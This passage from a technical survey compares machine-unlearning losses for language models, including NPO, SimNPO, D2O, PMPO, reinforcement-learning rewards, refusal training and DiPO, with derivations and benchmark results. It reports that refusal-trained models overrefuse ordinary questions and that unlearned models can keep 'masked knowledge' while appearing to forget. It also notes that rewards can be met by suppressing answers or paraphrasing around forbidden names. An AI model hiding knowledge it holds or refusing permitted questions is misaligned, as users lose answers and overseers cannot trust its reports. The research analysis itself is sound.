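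The second half of the classification loss is log(1 + exp(β·r(y_l))). Multiplying it by 2/β and averaging over the forget set gives the NPO loss. NPO therefore trains a binary classifier on only one of its two classes, which is another way to see why its loss has no minimum.

Jung and colleagues then bring the bound closer to the DPO loss by subtracting a *reward shift* δ from both scores. The additional terms become e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ), and their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. In practice, they set δ to a moving average of the midpoint between the mean scores of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. In the notation above, z = δ/β, and NPO is the thumbs-down half of the loss with δ = 0.

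If there is only a forget set and the imaginary preferred answer's score stays at zero, the midpoint δ is half the average score of the forget-set answers. When those answers have all reached β·r = −2, δ is −1 and the weight is 2σ(−1), or 0.54, instead of NPO's 0.24. The weight would shrink as if β were half as large. Using the midpoint would bring NPO closer to GA, whereas a positive KL divergence takes it further away.

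Jung and colleagues tested the shift for alignment on two preference datasets with StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. The plain classifier did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved the classifier in all four combinations of dataset and model, and in two of them it then did better than DPO.

The full method has a second correction, for thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers that come from different kinds of prompts. If users mostly praise a model's essays and criticize its code, the method gives more weight to criticized answers whose prompts resemble those of the praised answers. Unlearning would need to leave this correction out. A forget set about Montenegro and a retain set about other writers differ on purpose, so the correction would give almost no weight to the answers that the model should forget.

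### D2O and the model's own answers

Another possibility is to compare the unwanted answer with real answers that the model writes. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, do this in distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), an alignment method whose only human-labeled data are harmful answers. In their experiments, one reference model served for all answers and β was the same throughout, which makes the loss

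L_D2O(θ) = −E[ log σ( (β/K)·Σ r(y_i) − β·r(y_l) ) ]

Here y_1 to y_K are the model's own answers, K is 11, and the comparison point is their average log-ratio. Unlike KTO, D2O backpropagates through the comparison point, so training makes the model's own answers more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Averaging reduces the influence of any one bad sample.

Duan and colleagues also wrote down DPO without the preferred answer, at about the same time as Zhang and colleagues. This loss is the same as NPO except for the factor 2/β. They rejected it because they expected it to cause "catastrophic unlearning", but included it as a comparison when they trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They used a reward model to score harmfulness (lower is better) and GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

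| Training | Harmfulness | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| GA | 1.21 | 20% |
| DPO with human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | 32% |
| NPO form, no samples | −0.91 | 34% |
| D2O, samples without special instructions | 1.09 | 22% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 62% |

D2O was clearly the best of these, but the NPO form did about as well as DPO with human-labeled pairs. The NPO form's helpfulness score was only slightly lower than D2O's (−13.5 against −13.2, with the original at −11.9), so "catastrophic" is too strong a word here.

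The second-to-last row is the most informative. D2O's samples came from a model that had received additional instructions, including moral ones. Without those instructions, D2O reduced harmfulness less than the NPO form did. So comparing with the model's own answers was not enough. Most of the benefit depended on the instructions, which partly substituted for a preferred answer by making the model's answers better than the ones it would normally write.

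This difficulty is greater in unlearning. Suppose the reference model answers "historical fiction" 90% of the time and "romance" otherwise. Averaged over the model's samples, D2O raises the log-probability of "historical fiction" with weight 0.9 and that of "romance" with weight 0.1, while it lowers "historical fiction" with weight 1. The net push from "historical fiction" to "romance" is a tenth as strong as it would be if every sample were "romance", and it is weaker still if the model has memorized the answer better.

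### SimNPO and the removal of the reference model

All the comparison points so far involve the reference model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, a group that includes three of NPO's four authors, argue that this is a mistake, which they call *reference model bias*. Their method, SimNPO, follows SimPO, an alignment method that replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

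L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β)·E_forget[ log( 1 + exp( (β/|y|)·log π_θ(y|x) ) ) ]

SimPO also has a margin between good and bad answers. Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because a larger margin can make the model lose utility faster.

Dropping the reference model changes the comparison point from an answer whose probability hasn't moved to one that the model would give with certainty. If p is the (geometric) average probability of the answer's tokens, the gradient weight is

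2p^β / (1 + p^β) · 1/|y|

Suppose two 20-token answers have different average token probabilities p, 0.95 for a well-memorized one and 0.30 for a poorly memorized one. NPO initially gives both a weight of 1, while the first factor of SimNPO's weight, with β = 2, starts at 0.95 for the well-memorized answer and 0.17 for the other. If each answer's log-probability then falls by 20 nats, the average token probabilities drop to 0.35 and 0.11. The well-memorized answer is still far more likely to be generated, but NPO with β = 0.1 gives both a weight of 0.24.

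The main objection to the reference model is that it makes NPO measure how far an answer's probability has fallen, when the answer's current probability may be what matters. Fan and colleagues add that NPO can reduce the model's utility in the first epoch, while its gradient weights are still close to 1. Dividing by |y| also reduces the influence of long answers, which they found easier to unlearn.

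The argument that NPO gives strongly memorized answers too little weight has a doubtful step, which is that a high reference probability makes the weight small. When training starts, the current model gives these answers the same high probability as the reference model does, so the weight is 1. It becomes small only after the current model's probability for them has fallen.

Their experiments support the general complaint better than they support that explanation. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Both pass the 0.05 threshold, so the difference means little. On strongly memorized answers, however, NPO's forget quality was close to zero. Fan and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model on artificial sequences of ten symbols, which let them vary one property at a time. When one group of sequences to forget was shorter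 than the other, NPO disturbed the retained sequences more than SimNPO did at the same level of forgetting on the short group. When the model had never seen one of the groups, NPO treated the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

Over the whole 5% task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79, so both again passed the test. Their utilities were 0.58 and 0.57. The differences are larger on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting real news articles and books. After unlearning books, SimNPO scored 48 on questions about retained material, compared with 24 for NPO and 75 for the retrained model. But SimNPO scored 0 on questions about the forgotten books, while the retrained model scored 29.

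That overshoot is consistent with the choice of comparison point. A model retrained without these answers still assigns some of them a higher probability than others. For example, "historical fiction" is a likely genre, but the title of an invented novel is almost impossible to guess. SimNPO pushes every answer toward a low probability per token, and NPO pushes every answer down from its starting probability. Neither method estimates how likely the answer would be if the model had not been trained on it.

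### PMPO and gradient ascent with a KL penalty

Alignment researchers have also arrived at GA without starting from unlearning or DPO. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that works when every example is a failure. They call the method in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* PMPO (preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization).

They start from the distribution they would like the model to have, which is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its chance of being acceptable. The model learns this distribution by making answers drawn from it more likely. Now replace "the chance of being acceptable" with "one minus the chance of being unacceptable". The objective splits into two parts: make all the reference model's answers more likely, and make the unacceptable ones less likely. The first part amounts to minimizing KL(π_ref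 ‖ π_θ). With a weight c on the penalty (Abdolmaleki and colleagues call it β), the loss for rejected answers is

L(θ) = E_rejected[ log π_θ(y|x) ] + c·KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

The first term is the GA loss. Unlike the usual retain loss, the penalty applies to the prompts with rejected answers. Unlearning researchers have sometimes done the opposite. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 method that rewards distance from the original model on the forget set.

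With a large enough c, this loss has a minimum, unlike GA or NPO alone. If the Montenegro example has two possible answers, "historical fiction" at 90% and "romance" at 10%, setting the derivative to zero gives "historical fiction" a final probability of (0.9c − 1)/(c − 1), which is 80% for c = 2 and 40% for c = 1.2. Below c = 1.11 there is no minimum, and the probability goes to zero as it does under GA. For a single rejected answer, c has to exceed 1/π_ref(y|x), so an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time would need a c above 100. The penalty can stop the probability at a chosen value, but the c this requires differs from answer to answer.

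Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested learning from negative examples alone in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. The model proposed four actions in each situation, a learned value function ranked them, and the negative-only version trained on the two worst. It performed well when c was above 1 but could quickly collapse without the penalty. Training on good actions alone worked with every value of c they tried, so it is the negative examples that require the penalty.

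In a robot stacking task with a fixed dataset, imitating all the recorded attempts earned a reward of 24, and training on only the good ones earned 27. Adding the rejected attempts to plain imitation as negative examples raised the reward to 77, and combining all three raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed the dataset to make this effect strong. When they aligned Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, it could learn from negative examples alone if the penalty was strong enough, but it learned faster from positive and negative examples together.

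These results are the best evidence that negative-only training can be stable. However, the rejected answers in the control and language experiments were new samples from the model, so if the model switched from one bad answer to a paraphrase, the paraphrase could be among the next rejected samples. This is an important difference from unlearning, where the forget set usually contains one wording and never changes.

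### Reinforcement learning with a written reward

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's latest answers. For unlearning, developers can write the reward themselves instead of estimating it from human comparisons. For example, a rule could give one point to each answer that contains no forbidden names.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the term "reinforced unlearning" for training a model out of unwanted habits in the text it generates, such as repetition. When continuing a military biography, an ordinarily trained model wrote that the officer was promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. The model trained with Quark wrote that he was promoted once, to major general. Later work applied reinforcement learning to unlearning facts about people.

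When the reward is a written rule, the unwanted answer is again compared with the model's own answers, but the rule decides which of them are better. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Once every answer in a group satisfies the rule, all the scores are zero, and the reward no longer changes the model.

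The KL penalty also gives this training a definite endpoint in theory. If "historical fiction" gets a reward of 0 and every other answer gets 1, the optimal policy is the one worked out in the derivation of DPO, where "historical fiction" has a probability of about 0.04% for β = 0.1. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes their effective size, so an actual run may end at a different policy.

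Comparing answers within a group teaches the model nothing when they all get the same reward. If each answer has a 5% chance of avoiding the forbidden names, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight, because every answer contains a forbidden name. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training in two stages. The first fine-tunes the model to refuse the forget prompts, so that refusals appear among its samples. The second uses reinforcement learning on forget prompts and on similar prompts about other people, which GPT-4o-mini writes by replacing, say, Stephen King with J.K. Rowling.

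The reward has two parts. On a forget prompt, one is for matching a refusal template and the other is for naming the person. On a similar prompt, one is for not refusing and the other is for an answer that overlaps enough with the original model's. The KL penalty uses the model that has already learned to refuse as its reference, so the penalty no longer pulls the model being trained back toward the forgotten answers.

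With 12% of the forget set and 8% synthesized data, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 17.5% in forget quality and 16.3% in response naturalness over methods such as NPO and SimNPO. They tested on MUSE and on RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting well-known people that measures forgetting by the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. Their method rewards suppression, and this evidence can't distinguish suppression from removal, because a refusal has almost no overlap with the true answer whether or not the model still holds the fact.

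In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) examined how the design of the reward affects how fast a model forgets. They began with PURGE, an earlier method by three of them, which gives a reward of 1 if an answer contains no item from a list of forbidden names and phrases, and 0 otherwise. One alternative gives a reward of exp(−count/τ), where count is the number of forbidden items in the answer and a smaller τ means a harsher penalty. With τ = 0.5, one forbidden item reduces the reward to 0.14 and two reduce it to 0.02, so the model can learn from a group of answers that all contain forbidden items, if some contain fewer than others.

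Their other alternative uses PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to weight each item by how closely it is connected to the person. For Stephen King, *The Shining* counts for more than a minor associate does. The reward is one minus the total weight of the items that appear, with a minimum of zero. They trained Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to forget 20 people, one at a time, and measured the overlap with true answers after 1,500 steps.

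| Reward | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary (PURGE) | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

The PageRank reward achieved in 500 steps what the binary reward achieved in 1,500. Zaradoukas and colleagues say that both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one, but the exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary reward on all three measures. The differences between rewards are also small compared with the variation between people (a standard deviation of about 0.14 to 0.22). The gain in speed is therefore better supported than the gain in final forgetting.

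All three rewards had side effects. Fill-in-the-blank scores on related knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 0.60 to 0.46–0.47. General knowledge and reasoning scores changed little, but a fluency measure based on the variety of word sequences rose from 34 to about 132. Scores on a loss-based test for training data changed almost as much for retained text as for forgotten text, which suggests a broad change in the model. The rewards also count only listed names and phrases, so an answer that retells the plot of *The Shining* without them would earn the full reward.

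## Refusals and "I don't know" as the preferred answer

Developers can write a preferred answer instead of leaving it out. They usually choose "I don't know" or a similar refusal, which fits any question and doesn't reveal the information to be forgotten. They can train the model on the refusal alone, or pair it with the forget-set answer as the rejected response in an ordinary DPO loss.

### IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO

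*IDK fine-tuning* is supervised training on the forget prompts with a refusal, y_idk, as the answer:

L_IDK(θ) = −E_forget[ log π_θ(y_idk|x) ]

Maini and colleagues used it as one of their TOFU baselines. It corresponds to the half of DPO that NPO throws away. If we delete the rejected answer's term from the DPO loss instead of the preferred one, and double the result as before, we get

(2/β)·E_forget[ log( 1 + exp(−β·r(y_idk)) ) ]

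The gradient of this loss is the IDK fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(−β·r(y_idk)). With β = 0.1, this weight falls from 1 to 0.54 once the refusal's log-probability has risen by 10 nats. As β goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and the loss becomes IDK fine-tuning, just as NPO becomes GA.

IDK fine-tuning doesn't need a fading weight, though GA collapses without one. The gradient on a refusal token's logit has magnitude 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that token. Training drives π towards one, so the gradient shrinks towards zero. The loss also can't fall below zero.

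The drawback is that the answer to forget doesn't appear in the loss. In the Montenegro example, if training raises the refusal to 99% and the other answers keep their proportions, "historical fiction" falls from 90% to 0.9% and "romance" from 10% to 0.1%. The model almost always refuses, but when it does answer, it is as likely to be right as before.

*IDK-DPO* (some papers call it IdkPO) uses both halves, with the forget-set answer y as the rejected one:

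L_IDK-DPO(θ) = −(1/β)·E_forget[ log σ( β·r(y_idk) − β·r(y) ) ]

As in any DPO loss, each update has weight σ(β·r(y) − β·r(y_idk)). The comparison point z is now r(y_idk), which rises as the refusal becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1, the refusal has gained 10 nats and "historical fiction" has lost 20. The weight is then σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, about a tenth of its initial 0.5. NPO would still have about a quarter of its initial weight, because its weight depends only on the 20-nat loss.

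The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can widen that gap mostly by raising the probability of the refusal. Suppose the reference model gives a particular 20-token refusal a probability of e^(−28), or 1.4 nats per token. If training raises the refusal to 90% and leaves "historical fiction" at 9%, the gap is again about 30 nats and the weight about 0.05. Training would have almost stopped, even though the model would still name the genre one time in eleven.

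Zhang and colleagues prove the limit of small β only for NPO, but the same approximation works for IDK-DPO. When t is small, log(1 + e^(−t)) is approximately log 2 − t/2. Setting t to β·(r(y_idk) − r(y)) and letting β go to zero gives

L_IDK-DPO(θ) − (1/β)·log 2 → ½·E_forget[ −r(y_idk) ] + ½·E_forget[ r(y) ]

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the right side is ½·L_IDK + ½·L_GA plus a constant. With a small β, IDK-DPO is therefore half IDK fine-tuning and half gradient ascent. L_IDK can't fall below zero, but L_GA has no lower bound, so adding a refusal to the loss does not by itself prevent catastrophic collapse. The next term in the approximation, β/8 times the squared gap, counteracts this decrease only once the gap is no longer small compared with 1/β.

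### Plausible false answers

The retrained model would guess a genre for Montenegro, so a refusal is a poor imitation of it. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes AltPO, which uses plausible false answers as the preferred ones:

L_AltPO(θ) = E[ L_DPO(y_a, y) ] + w_r·L_retain(θ)

Here y_a is a false answer generated for that question, y is the forget-set answer, and w_r is the weight of the retain loss. AltPO generates several false answers per question because a model trained on only one tends to repeat it confidently, which spreads misinformation.

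The benefit of several false answers is clearer in the limit of small β, where half of the loss is supervised training on those answers. Supervised training fits the frequencies in its data, so if the false answers are romance, crime and fantasy, the model learns to spread its guesses over all three. The retrained model would behave similarly, but it would sometimes guess the true answer, historical fiction, which AltPO excludes from the false answers.

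Models trained with NPO can also give plausible false answers, even without being given any as training targets. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with NPO and a retain loss answered forget-set questions with incorrect sentences built on similar templates. Raising the retain loss weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but forget quality got worse again at a weight of 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. If so, the retain set partly substitutes for the missing preferred answer.

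*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues against false answers because they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty does. By its definition of honest unlearning, a model that gives a made-up genre for Montenegro has failed. But a retrained model would presumably give one too, so a method can't fully meet this standard and also match a retrained model.

### Preferred next-token distributions

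Writing preferred answers takes work and often knowledge of the subject. *Distribution Preference Optimization* avoids this by comparing probability distributions over the next token, which the method, DiPO, constructs from the model's own logits. It selects the most likely tokens (for example, the top 5%) and builds two distributions. One adds α times their logits and so strengthens what the model remembers, and the other subtracts the same amount. On the forget set, the weakened distribution π_w is the preferred one and the strengthened distribution π_l is the rejected one. The loss is

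L_DiPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β·(D_l − D_w + C) ) ]

where D_l is the KL divergence KL(π_l ‖ π_θ) summed over the positions in the answer, D_w is the same for π_w, and C is a constant that makes the inner bracket zero at the start of training. The link with DPO is exact in a special case. If π_w and π_l each put all their probability on a single token, D_l − D_w + C becomes the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios, and the loss is DPO for one token.

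Suppose there are only three possible tokens, "historical", "romance" and "crime", with logits of 4, 2 and 1, and only "historical" counts as likely.

| | historical | romance | crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Strengthened (α = 0.5) | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Weakened (α = 0.5) | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Whether the weakened distribution looks like a sensible guess by someone who doesn't know the answer depends on the overall level of the logits, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the weakened distribution then gives "historical" only 0.5%. So DiPO's target isn't an estimate of the retrained model's output distribution, even when it looks like one.

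On the retain set, DiPO reverses the roles and prefers the strengthened distribution. Much of its success comes from this reversal. With this retain term, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.84 on the 10% TOFU task. Replacing the term with an ordinary retain loss lowered forget quality to 0.00003 but raised utility from 0.56 to 0.65.

The table below sets out the whole family. In the last column, the limits leave out constants and, for KTO, a scale factor.

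| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Comparison point | Bounded below? | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | – | forget-set answer | – | no | has no β |
| IDK fine-tuning | refusal | – | – | yes | has no β |
| NPO | – | forget-set answer | log-ratio of zero | yes | GA |
| KTO (undesirable answers) | – | forget-set answer | KL divergence from the reference model | yes | GA |
| SimNPO | – | forget-set answer, averaged per token | an answer given with certainty | yes | GA, divided by answer length |
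| D2O | the model's own answers | forget-set answer | their average log-ratio | yes | half fine-tuning on own answers, half GA |
| IDK-DPO | refusal | forget-set answer | the refusal's log-ratio | yes | half IDK fine-tuning, half GA |
| AltPO | plausible false answers | forget-set answer | the false answer's log-ratio | yes | half fine-tuning on false answers, half GA |
| DiPO | weakened distribution | strengthened distribution | closeness to the weakened distribution | yes | half fine-tuning on the first, half GA on the second |

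Every loss with a β is bounded below, but it loses that bound as β → 0 because its limit contains a gradient ascent (GA) term. The bound comes from the logistic function, while the preferred answer changes what the model learns to output.

### Refusals in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain can contain the information to forget, so developers have to decide which part of the output the refusal should replace. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) extended TOFU with reasoning traces and compared three versions of this replacement on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper calls all three "preference optimization", but they are forms of IDK fine-tuning because their loss is the ordinary prediction loss on refusals.

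*Direct IDK* replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". *Answer IDK* replaces only the answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss. *Reasoned IDK* trains the model on reasoning that addresses the question, becomes hesitant and ends in uncertainty. The table below shows their scores on the 1% task, where higher is better in every column.

| Version | Utility | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning | Average |
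|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The average overstates how well Answer IDK works, since a model that works out the right answer in its reasoning and then claims not to know it has forgotten very little. With a harmonic mean, which Yoon and colleagues use within each column, Answer IDK would drop to 0.20, well behind Direct IDK at 0.44, and Reasoned IDK would stay at 0.60.

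The advantage of Reasoned IDK also shrinks as the forget set grows. On the 10% task it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.45 for gradient ascent on the reasoning alone. The model trained with Direct IDK had seemed to forget completely by the fourth epoch, but its refusals depended on reasoning before it answered. When Yoon and colleagues forced it to skip that step, it still gave answers that overlapped heavily with the true ones.

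### How the methods compare

Zhang and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024. Each example in their synthetic task had only two possible labels, so they used coin flips in place of refusals. With a retain loss added, IDK fine-tuning was the only method that did not come close to the retrained model on the forget set, probably because it trains the model to predict 50/50 and nothing in the retrained model's training does. DPO behaved much like NPO because the coin flip gives the label to be forgotten half of the time, and the pair then compares an answer with itself and contributes no gradient. The remaining pairs push the model away from the label to be forgotten, as NPO does. Both explanations depend on the coin flips, so this test provides little evidence about refusals.

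In the TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with GA, NPO, KTO, fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers (IDK), and DPO with those answers as the preferred responses (IDK-DPO). They ran most of these methods both with and without a retain loss. When the task was to forget 5% of the data, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

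TOFU's measure of forgetting puts refusals at a disadvantage because its truth ratio compares only wrong and correct answers. If "I don't know" takes probability from all other answers in equal proportion, the ratio hardly changes, and the test shows no forgetting. This result is fair if the aim is to match the retrained model, but not if the aim is just to stop the model from giving the answer.

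*Distribution Preference Optimization* gives more recent figures for the 10% task, taken at the epoch where each method had its best forget quality. Its DPO baseline presumably uses refusals as the preferred answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with retain loss | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| AltPO | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DiPO | 0.86 | 0.57 |
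| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 |

DPO clearly failed here, but the order of the other three methods is much less certain, since all of them pass the 0.05 threshold. The paper also reports DiPO's 0.86 both as the average of five runs and as the best of five, and the comparison with AltPO's best run is fair only if 0.86 is the best of five.

DiPO's results were weaker on the news articles of MUSE. It answered questions about retained articles almost as well as the original model, but it still scored 53 on questions about the forgotten ones, compared with 63 before unlearning and 33 for the retrained model. Sample answers also show how hard it is to judge forgetting. Asked about an invented author who writes in English, DiPO answered that her earlier works were in English and her newest ones are in Chinese. The paper counts this as successful forgetting, but it counts a similar answer from AltPO,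 that she usually writes in English, as a failure.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) is the best source for a ranking by people who weren't promoting a new method. In it, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues put nine unlearning methods, including IDK fine-tuning, IDK-DPO, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO, into one framework so that researchers could test them under the same conditions. They ranked eight methods by ten measures, and SimNPO, which has no preferred answer, came first, though they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

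Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures by training 30 models on some form of the forget set and 30 without it, then checking how well each measure distinguished the two groups. Word overlap with the true answer scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Overlap is especially misleading for refusals, as in the tests of RULE.

In 2026, Gu and colleagues tested nine methods for honesty as well as forgetting, and a different method, RMU, did best overall. RMU scrambles the model's internal features on the forget text, so it is outside the family of losses in the table. Even after unlearning with RMU, the model often gave made-up answers instead of "I don't know".

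### Refusing ordinary questions

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse, through IDK fine-tuning or IDK-DPO, tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions too. They consider this tolerable if developers only want to block unwanted content, but unsatisfactory if the model should behave like the retrained model.

The effect is severe when there is no retain loss. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to forget 10% of a set of invented people, using only the forget set. They measured the word overlap between the model's answers about the other people and the true answers.

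| Training | Overlap, retained people | Overlap, real people | Accuracy on forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.7 | 22.6 | – |
| GA | 20.6 | 17.5 | 25.3% |
| NPO | 29.7 | 23.2 | 30.8% |
| IDK-DPO | 5.7 | 4.2 | 36.9% |

A model that had never seen these people scored 25.2% on the classification test in the last column, so IDK-DPO was the furthest from having forgotten them. It also did the most damage to the retained answers. Its answers remained fluent, and on the retained people they were more fluent than those of GA or NPO. The model probably still knew about the retained people but refused to say what it knew, although Cai and colleagues didn't run the classification test on them.

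Refusals spread easily because every forget prompt has the same preferred answer. The updates from all the prompts add up, and the simplest way to lower the loss is to make "I don't know" more likely everywhere. AltPO's preferred answers differ from question to question, so the model can't lower the loss this way.

Refusals can also be too narrow. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that IDK fine-tuning mostly linked certain trigger patterns to the words "I don't know". The model often failed to refuse when they reworded the question.

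### Combining deletion with refusal

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to avoid both problems by giving the two jobs to different parts of the system. Training removes the knowledge, and a rule that runs when someone asks a question decides whether to refuse. Their objection to deletion alone is that it suppresses particular answers and can leave the model producing gibberish. Their objection to refusal alone is that the knowledge stays in the model. (By refusal they mean filters and instructions added to an unchanged model, so the second objection doesn't directly address IDK fine-tuning, though it may apply there as well.)

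The rule needs a sign that the model has no answer. Yang and colleagues use the *free energy* of the next-token prediction,

E = −T·log Σ exp( z(v)/T )

where z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a temperature. They interpret low energy as a sign of a confident answer and high energy as a sign that the model is choosing words more or less at random. Training pushes the energy of forget prompts away from that of retained ones, and the model refuses when the energy crosses a threshold. They report average gains over earlier methods of 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models across three benchmarks.

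Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. In a three-token example with T = 1, the logits 10, 0 and 0 give a near-certain prediction and an energy of −10.0. The logits 0, 0 and 0 give a pure guess and an energy of −1.1, which fits the interpretation. But the logits 10, 10 and 10 also give a pure guess, and their energy is −11.1, lower than that of the confident prediction. A model could therefore raise its energy on the forget prompts by lowering all its logits equally, without changing the probability of any answer. The refusal rule would then work perfectly even though nothing had been deleted. Energy alone can't show whether this happens in practice.

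### Honesty and concealment

Developers also use refusals to make models more honest. A model that doesn't know something should say so, and the training data for this look just like the data for IDK-DPO.

Suppose one model has been trained on text about Carmen Montenegro and another hasn't, but both answer "historical fiction" when asked for her genre, the second by guessing. Both are then trained with DPO on the same preference pair, with "I don't know" preferred over "historical fiction". This teaches the second model to say it doesn't know when it doesn't, but teaches the first to withhold an answer it does know. The DPO loss doesn't depend on whether the rejected answer was memorized or guessed. Each model serves as its own reference, so all log-ratios start at zero and both models start with the same loss and weight.

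Any difference has to come from how developers choose the pairs. To choose theirs in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B each question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, ten times. They counted a question as known if all ten answers were correct and as unknown otherwise. For unknown questions, they preferred "I don't know" over one of the model's wrong answers, and for known questions, they preferred a correct answer over "I don't know". They fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then applied DPO to pairs built from the other half.

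The results below are percentages of all test questions. The total counts both correct answers and justified refusals as truthful.

| Method | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
| IDK fine-tuning with known questions | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
| Ideal | 45.05 | 54.95 | 100 |

Supervised training made the model too cautious, and it wrongly refused 19% of the questions. DPO recovered most of the lost answers, which is consistent with the design of its pairs, since on known questions DPO directly lowers the probability of a refusal. Unlearning could do the same by adding pairs from the retain set in which the true answer is preferred over a refusal. However, DPO's advantage depends on the questions. On a harder set where the model knew only a quarter of the answers, DPO scored 66.51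 and supervised training scored 69.92, because refusing more often improved the score there.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to teaching concealment. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse questions that another model, either Mistral or Baichuan, couldn't answer. Because these labels didn't match Llama's own abilities, some of them trained it to refuse questions it could answer. Wrongful refusals rose from 19% of all questions to 28% with Mistral's labels and 36% with Baichuan's. Part of the increase may come from the larger number of refusals in these datasets, but it is still what one would expect if a model can learn to refuse based on its own uncertainty only when the training data follow that uncertainty.

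An unlearning dataset trains the model to refuse questions in the forget set even though it can answer them. The model can also answer the questions in the retain set, so its uncertainty doesn't indicate which questions to refuse. Its refusals have to depend on something else, such as the author's name.

Even the honesty data contain some concealment, because the threshold of ten correct answers out of ten counts a question as unknown when the model gets it right nine times. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) is more cautious. It teaches Llama 3.2-3B to express uncertainty only when all five sampled answers to a question are wrong. The model then adds a special "I don't know" token after its answer instead of replacing it, so nothing is hidden from users. On general questions, the model marked 11% of its correct answers as uncertain, compared with 50% under R-Tuning, an earlier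 method that sorts questions into known and unknown. On science questions, the share was 4%, compared with 44%. Accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

An unlearned model's "I don't know" is honest only if the knowledge is really gone. Gu and colleagues tested this on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about dangerous knowledge. A model trained with a version of IDK fine-tuning often refused open questions about biology, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions remained high, where a model without the knowledge would score about 25%. They call this "masked knowledge". They also repeated each question after a refusal and counted the refusal as honest only if the model refused again. A model that refuses 80% of questions but answers half of those when asked again scores 40%.

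Refusals can also be spurious in the other direction. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, some models trained with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. These models chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when it was the fifth option instead, so they had not learned to recognize what they didn't know.

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, changes the order by starting with a model that RMU has already made to forget, then training its internal features towards those of a refusal. After two rounds of questions, the resulting model refused nearly twice as often as the next-best method's. Training a model to refuse after unlearning is honest, provided that RMU has removed the knowledge and not just made it harder to reach.

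## What the losses ask for and what unlearning asks for

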